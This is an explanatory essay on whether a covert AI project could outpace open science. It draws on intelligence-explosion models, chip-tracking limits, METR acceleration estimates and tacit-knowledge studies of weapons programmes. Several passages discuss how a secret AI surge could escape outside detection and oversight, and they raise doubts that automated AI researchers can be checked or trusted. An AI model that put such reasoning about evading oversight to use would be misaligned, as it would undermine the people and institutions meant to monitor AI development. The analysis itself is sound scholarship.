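# Could a covert AI project outpace open science without outside validation?

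## What the question asks and what open science provides

Open science is research whose authors publish their methods and results, so that anyone qualified can use, test and correct them. Most university research works this way. A secret project, whether a government or a business runs it, keeps its methods and results from outside scientists. Weapons laboratories and code-breaking agencies do this, as do many companies with a process to protect.

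The question is whether a secret artificial intelligence (AI) project could pull far ahead of open science when nobody outside it checks its results. An old and respectable argument says it could not, because science advances through scientists publishing their work and criticising one another's. The newer argument that it could rests largely on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of the researchers and engineers who build better AI. A project with enough of these systems might need outside colleagues less.

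The question is a practical one in December 2026. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, hold unreleased models (used or tested internally but not offered to the public) that are far more powerful than their public ones. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future models internal permanently.

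### Hidden projects and closed projects

People who argue about secret research often have two different kinds of project in mind, and evidence against one kind may not apply to the other. A hidden project conceals its own existence. A closed project is publicly known, and the company or agency running it withholds only its methods, its results or its best model.

The existence of a large AI project is hard to conceal because the project leaves traces. One source of these is the people involved, who include researchers, data centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A project can compartmentalise the work so that each person knows only what their task requires. But even a carefully compartmentalised state project would probably employ many people, and any of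 them might talk.

A covert project also needs chips. Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 AI chip. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), investigators can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and probably much of the remainder, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could not exceed that number and is probably well below it. The same paper concludes that a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, though nobody can rule it out with full confidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts of electricity, enough that a power grid analyst might notice. It also estimates that chip performance per watt rises about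 1.6-fold a year, so a year later the same computing power would need only about 80 megawatts.

A closed project can hire, buy chips and build in full view, and it can sell a weaker model to pay for a stronger one. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use "internal deployment" to mean making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and some to be used only there. Monitoring data centres reveals little about this internal use. The research group Epoch AI, which maps data centres from satellite images and public records, concedes that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much (quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

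The two kinds can also overlap. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a well-known company that secretly uses its best AI to speed up AI research while serving modest models to customers. The essay's author considers this scenario somewhat unlikely but plausible. A standard objection to secret AI projects is that nobody could hide the computing power and energy they need. This objection has real force against a hidden project but very little against this one, because the company would already have an innocent reason for its data centres.

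### What it would mean to outpace open science

"Outpace" can mean that a project reaches some result first, that it stays ahead result after result, or that it turns its lead into usable military, commercial or political power. A project can easily achieve one of these without another. A laboratory may reach a result first but lose its advantage within weeks, once others learn that the result is possible. A group may also know something for years without being able to act on it. For example, physicists around the world understand the principles behind nuclear warheads well, but only state-sponsored programmes have produced the weapons.

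Lead time is the most useful measure, because the other senses of the word depend on it. It is the length of time by which a secret project reaches a given result before the open world does. For a result *R*,

lead time(*R*) = date at which the open world reaches *R* − date at which the project reaches *R*.

A project that reaches three successive results six months before open science each time has a head start, but both are moving at the same speed. If the gaps are six, ten and eighteen months, the project is outpacing open science in the full sense. The same measure applies to codes and aircraft, and historians can often find out when each side reached a result once archives open. While a project is still under way, only insiders know when it reached a result, and open science has yet to reach it.

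Lead time has another weakness. A six-month lead may be a small gap in ability under ordinary progress but an enormous one during a capability surge, when a project's AI improves much faster than the progress visible outside. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* raises the question of whether society would notice and adjust in time if the surge took only a few months. A lead time therefore means little unless one also knows how fast the project is progressing and how quickly outsiders can react.

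### What a secret project may need from outside

A project that keeps its own work secret may still depend on outsiders for published knowledge, equipment and testing.

The classic argument about published knowledge is a thought experiment by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962). In *The Republic of Science*, he asked what would happen if every scientist worked in complete isolation. He argued that they would carry on for a while with problems drawn from what everyone already knew, but those would run out, no new ones of any value would arise, and progress would stop. He compared research to a giant jigsaw puzzle. If the pieces are divided among helpers who work separately, hardly any will fit together. If each helper instead gets a copy of the whole set, the team does little better than its best member. The work goes quickly only when the helpers work in sight of one another,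 because each piece placed shows the others what to try next.

A secret project is not quite so isolated, because it can read what others publish while sharing nothing itself. But it loses outsiders' responses to its own work. How much this matters depends on how many people work on the project and whether they can see each other's work. On Polanyi's reasoning, compartmentalisation should therefore do more damage than secrecy towards outsiders, because it keeps the project's own members from seeing and responding to each other's work. Compartmentalisation is routine in government. Under the American rules described in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a report from the US National Academies, people need both a security clearance and a "need to know" what is in a classified file before they can read it.

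Polanyi partly acknowledged the limits of his argument. He set aside the large body of work in industrial and government laboratories. His claim that central direction would bring science almost to a halt concerns discoveries that nobody could have planned, so it applies only partly to a project with a known target. One of his own anecdotes even counts against his argument. In January 1945 a BBC panel asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The atomic bomb, which Polanyi counted as such a use, followed within months. The secret project had used forty years of published physics in a way that two eminent outsiders could not guess.

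Some knowledge is never published. Polanyi held that the methods of scientific inquiry are hard to state explicitly and pass only from master to apprentice, as an art does. This is usually called tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by practice and pass on in person, and that documents do not capture. A secret project therefore cannot get everything it needs by reading, and must hire people who have done the work elsewhere. Rivals who obtain the project's documents may likewise be unable to repeat what it did.

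Fields differ greatly in how much they depend on equipment, and the National Academies report compares three. Nuclear weapons require know-how and materials that only industrial-scale processes can produce. Cryptographers can work with pencil and paper, or at most with computers that anyone can buy. Biology falls in between. AI is hard to place on this scale because its ideas spread as easily as those in cryptography, but its largest models run on hundreds of thousands of chips, which hardly any project can make for itself.

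### How outside validation works

Outside validation means that a result is checked by people who neither belong to the project nor answer to its leaders. The second condition matters as much as the first, because a reviewer whose career depends on the project's success has a reason to find that it succeeded.

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account of why this checking matters in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He described four norms that scientists hold each other to: judging claims by impersonal criteria, sharing findings as common property, acting disinterestedly, and practising organised scepticism, which meant suspending judgement and examining beliefs by logic and evidence. He wrote that secrecy is the antithesis of the norm of common property. Merton also thought fraud was very rare in science, but he saw no good evidence that scientists were unusually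 upright people. He attributed the rarity of fraud to the "exacting scrutiny of fellow experts". If he was right, a secret project staffed by the same people with the same ambitions would lack much of what keeps them accurate.

Merton was describing norms and did not compare error rates in open and secret work. He also mentions Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century natural philosopher whose colleagues admired and resented him for leaving important discoveries unpublished. Cavendish's science was sound without their review. Work can therefore be right without scrutiny by others, so the argument has to be about how often unchecked work goes wrong and how long the errors last.

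The most familiar form of checking is peer review, in which a journal sends a manuscript to specialists who look for faults before publication. Polanyi explained why this can work even though each scientist understands only a small part of science. Scientists can also judge the fields next to their own, and these areas of competence overlap in chains that connect every discipline. A project of a few hundred people has a much smaller network, with gaps where no member is competent to object. The American biological weapons programme, for example, was so secret that it became isolated from most life scientists.

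Review is fallible, however. In 1947 the *Proceedings of the Royal Society* published experiments by Lord Rayleigh that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing improbably large energies to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the work, but they did not believe it, and nobody thought it worth repeating. Polanyi concluded that they had lost nothing by ignoring it. The field had informally rejected a result that the journal had accepted. But he admitted that the same informal judgement sometimes suppresses original work for a time. A covert project would lose this check on its results, but it would also avoid that suppression.

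Replication goes further than review because other people repeat the work with their own instruments, materials and habits. It can expose errors from one laboratory's equipment, or from an assumption all its members share, that rereading would not reveal. The 1982 Corson report, an American study of scientific communication and national security quoted in the National Academies report, said a main reason for openness is that others can verify or debunk new findings. It added that open communication saves people from needlessly repeating each other's work. A secret project can benefit from this by reading open research, while outsiders who cannot see its results may repeat its work.

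Use by outsiders is the least formal check and perhaps the hardest to imitate. People who had no part in building a system use it for purposes, and make mistakes, that its builders did not foresee. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), when an AI company releases a model, public scrutiny reveals problems and the company often responds with improvements, whereas internal use generates no such signals. Even cryptographers, whose work is to protect secrets, have long argued that only the key should be secret and that anyone should be able to attack the algorithm, so that people find its flaws early.

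AI companies have recently provided some small demonstrations of the value of outside checking. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level mathematics problems and posted its attempts. The company thought the proof for the second problem was probably correct. Six days later it withdrew that judgement in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) because of the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. OpenAI's own mathematicians, though capable, had missed the error.

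A formal proof, written so that a program such as Lean can check every step, removes much of that risk. OpenAI supplied one for each result in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The results came from an internal version of a model it had not yet released. The program checked the logic, but outsiders who knew the literature still had to check what was new. Mathematicians told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, contrary to the company's statement that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI changed the wording.

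A closed project can invite such checks without releasing its model. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had raised the proven minimum share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture, from 41.6% to 67.2%. (An unreleased Claude has since proved the full hypothesis.) Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that two staff mathematicians validated the paper, Claude produced a formal proof, and two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the argument. The company chose which result to show and to whom. A covert project could hardly ask outsiders for such a review without revealing that it exists.

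### Where the views divide

Almost everyone accepts that secret projects borrow from open science. They disagree about how much more a project needs from open science once it has read the literature and bought its machines. Those who expect secrecy to hurt a project think that errors will accumulate unnoticed and that new ideas will become scarce, as Polanyi predicted. Those who expect a secret project to do well reply that AI systems could give it thousands of tireless helpers. Much of the dispute is about whether these helpers would criticise each other as strangers do or share the same blind spots, and about which AI results a project can test for itself.

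People also disagree about pace. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the companies furthest ahead use AI to automate their own researchers and so extend their lead. A reader who replied to the secret-explosion essay doubted that progress would jump like that, and expected cheap models slightly behind the frontier to do much of the same work, making any lead less valuable. The essay's author answered that progress could feel smooth inside a company and still look sudden to everyone else. Their exchange reflects a deeper disagreement about whether employees, rival companies or foreign intelligence services would discover a large lead, and persuade others that it was real, before the project could use it.

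## The case that a secret project could pull ahead

A secret project that relies on human researchers needs many of them to move quickly, but each one is another person who might reveal it. People who think a secret AI project could pull far ahead believe that automating AI research would ease this trade-off and could make progress so fast that outsiders would have little time to catch up.

### Why fewer people would need to know

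*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* makes the fullest argument about secrecy. Its author expects that within a few years AI companies will build systems that speed up AI research so much that AI soon surpasses human intelligence in every interesting domain, which is known in the field as an intelligence explosion. The essay's main claim is that if an explosion comes in the next few years, it may well come in secret. It does not try to prove that one will happen.

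A company would need a motive for secrecy, since publicity brings it customers, staff and investors. The author thinks the incentives would change once AI systems could do research, because a company might then gain more by using its best systems to develop better AI than by renting them to millions of people. It might also want to hide its progress from rivals, who might race harder, from its government, which might shut it down or nationalise it, and from hostile states, which could quickly close the gap by stealing the system. The government might want secrecy too, because the first country to have superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would gain a huge strategic advantage, and large military projects are secretive by default. When the author wrote, AI companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. Mills's reporting suggests that this is no longer true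 of Anthropic and OpenAI.

One argument is that if AI systems can replace research engineers, a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, and only that team would need to understand the whole project. The usual objection is that an intelligence explosion would take enormous resources, so hundreds of employees would know about it, too many to keep it secret. On this argument, the objection wrongly assumes that the workforce would be mostly human.

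AI workers would also be cheaper to control. The author imagines a researcher on a secret military project in North Korea whose superiors watch and restrict everything he does. The author thinks many autocracies would run all their projects this way if it were affordable and did not make people less productive. AI systems might meet both conditions. They have no legal rights, and because they are software, their owner can copy them, supervise them completely and tell each one only what its task requires. The author also expects AI to reduce the drawbacks of compartmentalisation for the remaining human staff. If that is right, it weakens the objection drawn from Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle, that people who cannot see each other's work make slow progress. But the essay supports the point with reasoning alone, and its author warns that it may not meet readers' standards of rigour.

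The last step is that an explosion lasting only a few months would give outsiders little time to react. Most of the data centre construction would come before the explosion started, so they might see no new building work while it was under way. Even with all these steps, the author thinks a secret explosion is somewhat unlikely.

### How AI research could feed on itself

All this matters much less if AI research speeds up only a little. The essay largely assumes that a surge lasting months is possible. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue for that possibility in detail in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought.

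Developers can improve AI by using more computing power or by writing better software, which here means everything except the hardware: training methods, data, the design of the model and the tools around it. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if the stock of chips stopped growing once AI systems could do all the research on software. These systems would improve the software, and the same chips could then run more of them, or more capable ones, which would improve the software further. If this loop makes progress go faster and faster, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

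The initial workforce could be very large, because training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. By the report's estimate, a developer with enough chips to train a leading model in 2025 could then have run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years the number would reach many millions. But the first systems able to do the work might think slowly. If one needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect falling running costs to remove this disadvantage fairly soon.

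Diminishing returns work against the loop, since researchers find the easy improvements first. The report uses a toy model to compare the two forces. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The pace of progress then depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for another doubling rises.

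| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months taken | Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers triples with each doubling, every doubling takes longer than the last and progress keeps slowing. If the number rises by only half, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Any number of doublings would then fit within eight months, which would mean infinite progress by the eighth month. No real system could do that, and Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress at some point, perhaps only after enormous gains.

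The dividing line is a doubling of the papers needed, because the workforce also doubles. To apply this to real research, the report defines the returns to software research, *r*, as the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If *r* stays constant, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many workers do it. Hence

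time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2.

When *r* is 1, the ratio is 1 and software keeps doubling at a steady pace. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With *r* = 3, the next four doublings take about 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With *r* = 0.7, they take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even with *r* = 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the yearly progress of leading AI systems in 2025 from software and hardware together.

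### Whether returns are high enough

The most relevant historical estimate of *r* in the report comes from Epoch AI's work on image recognition between 2012 and 2022. Its central value is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central value is 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. These figures cover only gains in efficiency. After allowing for new abilities and improvements made after the main training, Eth and Davidson raise their best guess to between 1 and 4.

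They then lower it again, to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all this progress while computing power was growing. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so a large group of AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend much of its time waiting. But according to the report, better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, and small experiments can often stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted certain properties of its model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

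Training time could also slow progress, since a leading model may take months to train. But developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later run took three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months, or into twenty months if each took nine-tenths as long. On this reasoning, training time would delay an explosion without preventing it, provided that *r* stayed above 1 after developers had used some of their gains to shorten training.

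Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions at between 30% and 60%, which seems fair given the mixed evidence. The outcome is less certain for a secret project. Epoch measured research effort in image recognition by counting researchers who had published papers, so its estimate describes a field whose members could read and test one another's work. A closed group of AI systems might get lower returns from the same effort.

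If the loop does work, it suits a secret project well. It needs no new factories, because its gains come from software running on chips the project already has. Purchases of chips and electricity, which are among the few things outsiders can watch, would not reveal this progress. The loop also needs no outside scientists, because the AI systems propose the ideas, run the experiments and study the results on the project's own computers. But this second advantage is partly assumed in the model, which treats research effort as a single quantity that grows with the number and ability of the AI researchers. The model leaves out criticism from outsiders, so it cannot show what a project would lose without it.

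### Why its holders think the time is near

In 2025, the idea that AI could speed up its own development was mostly theoretical. In November 2026, several forecasters concluded that this feedback loop may already have begun, largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

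The estimate is rough. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The public therefore has an outside check on the conclusion but cannot repeat it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's central conclusions that it observed no diminishing returns strong enough to stop progress from accelerating further. One would expect this if *r* were above 1, although the model assumes a fixed stock of chips and Anthropic's has not stayed fixed.

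The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was now speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By then, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028.

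They reached the 2027 date in several ways. A straight-line extension of recent progress gives July to September 2027, while extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When the group adjusted its main model to fit the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027. These methods are less independent than they look, because much of their data comes from one company.

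The group's views have also changed considerably within the year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid automation. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, the same three reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed. At that time, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer for November. They think AI research has sped up in a way that surprised even people who were looking for it, but the estimate from Anthropic could instead be too high.

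The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason for the change is that AI went in about three years from adding numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Patel concedes that AI has been much better at solving well-defined problems than at asking deep new questions. But Patel argues that persistent trial and error, combined with wide reading, is worth more in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies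 mostly want to know which recipe trains a better model.

Patel also cites the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

Other researchers give lower probabilities. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, against more than 50% for Kokotajlo. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Even a planner who accepted Erdil's figure could not dismiss the possibility of a surge.

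### Customers, investors and rivals

The forecasts concern how fast AI will improve, not whether a project could use that speed in secret. The secret-explosion essay lists several reasons to doubt that one could. One is that training a powerful model may require data from large numbers of customers using an up-to-date version. The essay has no specific answer to this. A company that sold a weaker model would still collect some data, but it would learn mostly about that model's mistakes.

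Patel offers a better reply in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Working with a Princeton student, Patel compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, than model design did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text, which AI researchers could do without customers. The comparison covered only public datasets and pre-training, so customers may still matter in the later stages, where models learn to do practical tasks.

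Money is a harder constraint for a company than for a government. The essay estimates that an intelligence explosion might cost anywhere from $70 million to $2 trillion, and uses $10–100 billion as a working figure. Private investors have financed projects towards the lower end of that range, including the Channel Tunnel, at about $21 billion in current money, and a $54 billion gas project. A company could also keep selling weaker models, which are cheaper to run and need less protection, and offer limited access to a better one in an industry such as quantitative finance, where good analysis is very profitable. A government could pay for the whole project, but it would want to know what it was funding, so more people would learn the secret.

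The commenter on the essay who doubted that a small lead would be worth much was thinking of competition between companies. The commenter added that Chinese developers reportedly find it far cheaper to copy from a step or two behind. The author replied that people are investing heavily in AI despite current competition, and that the argument doesn't require a single project, since perhaps three could attempt an intelligence explosion at once. The commenter found a small number somewhat reassuring, because governments might be able to police one or two firms.

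Neither of them considered the returns condition, which largely determines how much a narrow lead matters. Suppose two projects have identical systems and chips, but one starts the loop two months before the other. With *r* = 3, the leader's software has doubled five times by about day 73, making it 32 times better, while the follower has not completed its first doubling. With *r* = 0.7, the leader has doubled only twice by then, and its later doublings soon take more than two months each. The commenter's point therefore holds if returns are low but fails if they are high, because a rival two months behind may then be too far behind in ability to catch up.

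This arithmetic assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Lifland and colleagues doubt that a project could ensure this. They think that if a company builds a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method used to train it, and perhaps the model itself.

### What must be true for the case to hold

For a secret project to pull far ahead in this way, its AI systems must do nearly all of AI research, including choosing what to study. METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers and does not yet show that AI systems can do this. The project must also have enough chips to begin, and returns must stay above 1 with a limited stock of chips and no outside criticism. Finally, it must be able to tell from its own tests whether each new system is really better than the last, because a loop that builds on false improvements would go wrong faster than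 a human team could.

The AI workers must also do what their owners ask. The essay concedes in a footnote that their usefulness depends on being able to check that they are "actually" doing their tasks, and Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher trustworthy. Finally, the surge must finish before a rival copies it or a credible leak prompts a government to intervene. A project that met only some of these conditions could still gain a useful lead of several months, as companies with unreleased models may already have done, but it would have no particular reason to expect that lead to grow.

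## The case that secrecy would slow a project or mislead it

Eth and Davidson's model includes no penalty for isolation, but critics of secret research think there is one. Some expect a secret project to move more slowly. Others, including people who expect an intelligence explosion soon, think it could move very fast and still be badly wrong about what it had built.

### Know-how that documents leave out

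Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, argues in detail that secrecy slows research. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued from past programmes that having the materials, equipment and scientific papers does not guarantee that a state or terrorist group can build a biological weapon. People must also be able to use them, and that depends heavily on how leaders organise and manage the work. Officials have often assumed that the materials, equipment and papers are enough.

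The difficulty lies in tacit knowledge, which people may have without realising it. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalled asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could do what his programme had done. He said it would be easy. She asked him to go through the work stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else the group would have to know. By the end he had changed his mind. She had the same experience with former American weapons scientists.

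Even experts from a neighbouring field needed years to learn weapons work. In the 1970s the Soviet programme staffed a new laboratory with leading virologists from a nearby university, who took about five years to learn the work even with experienced people from another facility teaching them. American veterans, whose programme had started with nobody to teach them, said they had needed about two decades.

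Much of this knowledge is also spread across a team, with each member holding only a part. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discuss Ouagrham-Gormley's later book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, and mention an influenza study that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out. The eight-page article that followed could not include everything the team had learned. Tacit knowledge is a burden on all research, including openly published work like this study, but Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert projects find it harder to build up.

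People acquire such knowledge by working side by side, asking questions and admitting mistakes. A project that fears detection spreads its sites out, restricts who may talk to whom and sometimes has to move. According to the book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, preventing detection imposes conditions "that conflict with knowledge production". Soviet officials, for example, avoided links between the laboratories in their bioweapons programme so that nobody would know too much, which caused repeated trouble when work passed from research to production. Eden and colleagues report that the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its operation out of Tokyo for security reasons.

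It is hard to say how much of the damage came from secrecy. The Soviet programme also suffered from central planning, shortages and political interference, and together these pressures led some staff to fake results. The American programme did poorly largely because it had low priority and no unified management. No country has run an open biological weapons programme for a fair comparison. The record supports the claim that secrecy makes research harder, but it is not enough to estimate the delay.

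### Judgement in the nuclear laboratories

Nuclear weapons make a useful second case because their materials behave far more predictably than living organisms. For a 1995 paper, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. MacKenzie reprinted the paper almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

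By the late 1980s the American designers had the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines, but they told the interviewers that they still relied on judgement, a feel for which of a program's predictions to trust. A newcomer with a background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to master the job, working beside senior colleagues. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because, he said, it was "too dynamic."

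MacKenzie and Spinardi recognised that some of these witnesses had an interest in the answer. A ban on nuclear testing was under discussion, and designers who opposed it had reason to stress how much their work depended on experience. So the two researchers also examined how the ability to build the bomb had spread. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet designers set out to copy it. Stalin gave the work top priority, but it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken over the original. Britain also took longer, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. The comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war.

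This evidence can also favour secret projects. If outsiders cannot repeat a project's work from documents alone, tacit knowledge protects whoever is ahead. A covert latecomer is slowed by having to rebuild skills that others already have, but a secret project that developed those skills first keeps its lead for longer. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could steal a new training method, but the theft would then be less worrying, since the thief might need months of practice to make the method work.

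MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against overstating their case. Later projects know that the task is possible, which encourages and focuses them. They may also find people with relevant skills in civilian industry, and they may not need as elaborate a programme as earlier ones. An AI project trying to catch up has the first two advantages, since it can see what rivals release and can hire from them. A leading project has less of this help, because nobody has yet shown that its next step will work.

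### Whether AI know-how is easier to copy

Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded some of the barriers that tacit knowledge poses to weapons programmes. But they conclude that analysts who neglect tacit knowledge still underestimate the difficulties these programmes face and get a distorted picture of the threat.

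Lynn Eden, introducing the discussion by Eden and colleagues, asked whether Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would still hold with new gene-editing tools, and left the question open. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary, Ouagrham-Gormley thinks new tools, including AI, do not overcome the barrier because they create problems that take new expertise to solve.

AI research seems more open to this kind of erosion than laboratory biology. Most of it is software, so a project can store its code, data, settings and results in files, and a new colleague can use them to rerun an old experiment. MacKenzie and Spinardi observe that copying a computer program is much easier than writing one, whereas re-creating a tacit skill may be as hard as creating it was. The more of its know-how a project keeps in files, the less it should lose by restricting contact between people.

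Their interviews suggest that this point has limits. The weapons designers had also put much of their knowledge into software, yet newcomers still needed years to learn when to trust it. People who train large AI models presumably learn in a similar way to judge which results from small experiments will hold at full scale. A repository records what they did but may contain little about why they abandoned the alternatives.

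The argument changes more if AI systems do the research themselves. In 1995, when programmers often tried to write down an expert's rules, MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to capturing human expertise in a machine. Today's models learn from examples and acquire abilities that even their developers cannot express as rules. Those abilities are stored in the model's parameters, which a computer can copy exactly. If an AI system developed good research judgement through long practice, and its developer trained that experience into the model, every new copy would have the same judgement without an apprenticeship.

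Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends on people being unable to write the skill down, so that it spreads only through personal contact, which secrecy restricts. Copying a model transfers its skills without personal contact, even if no one can write them down. Her argument would still apply to the human staff, and to the years before AI systems can do most of the work. It would also apply if models turned out to be poor at retaining what they learn on the job.

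### How much a handicap would matter

Even an automated project might lose some speed by working in secret. Eth and Davidson's model can show when that would matter, although they do not use it for this purpose. Suppose secrecy halves what each AI researcher achieves. If returns are *r* = 3 and the first doubling of software efficiency would take an open project a month, the first five doublings take the secret project about 146 days, compared with 73 for an open project with the same chips and systems. But the secret project still accelerates, because the ratio between one doubling time and the next depends only on *r*, so a fixed handicap delays an explosion without preventing it.

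A handicap that grows is more serious. If each doubling makes secrecy *k* times as costly as it was before, on top of the usual diminishing returns, then

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = *k* × 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2.

Progress stops accelerating once *k* reaches 2^(1 − 1/*r*). With *r* = 3 that is about 1.59, so the handicap from secrecy would have to grow by 59% with every doubling. With *r* = 1.2, growth of 12% would be enough. Since Eth and Davidson's best guess for *r* runs from 0.5 to 2, a modest but growing handicap could determine whether progress keeps accelerating.

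Polanyi predicted that isolated scientists would run out of good problems, which is this kind of growing handicap. Poor contact between colleagues looks more like a fixed handicap, at least while the human staff stays small. Neither the biological nor the nuclear record measures *k*, so they can't show whether secrecy would stop a surge or only delay it.

### Erdil's slower forecast

Ege Erdil's doubts about a rapid surge apply to open projects as well as secret ones, because the 2040 date for full automation and the 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 are forecasts for AI in general. The shortage of chips for experiments, which Eth and Davidson also take into account, could support dates like these. A project that had to hide its purchases would be at least as short of chips as any other.

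Slower automation would make Ouagrham-Gormley's argument more important. If AI systems could not do all the work until 2040, a secret project would have to rely partly on people for more than a decade. It would need to recruit replacements, train them in person and keep former employees quiet, while scientists working openly would have years to reach the same results. Still, the 20% is a substantial probability for little more than two years, so someone who accepts it can doubt that a surge is near and still think a secret one deserves attention now.

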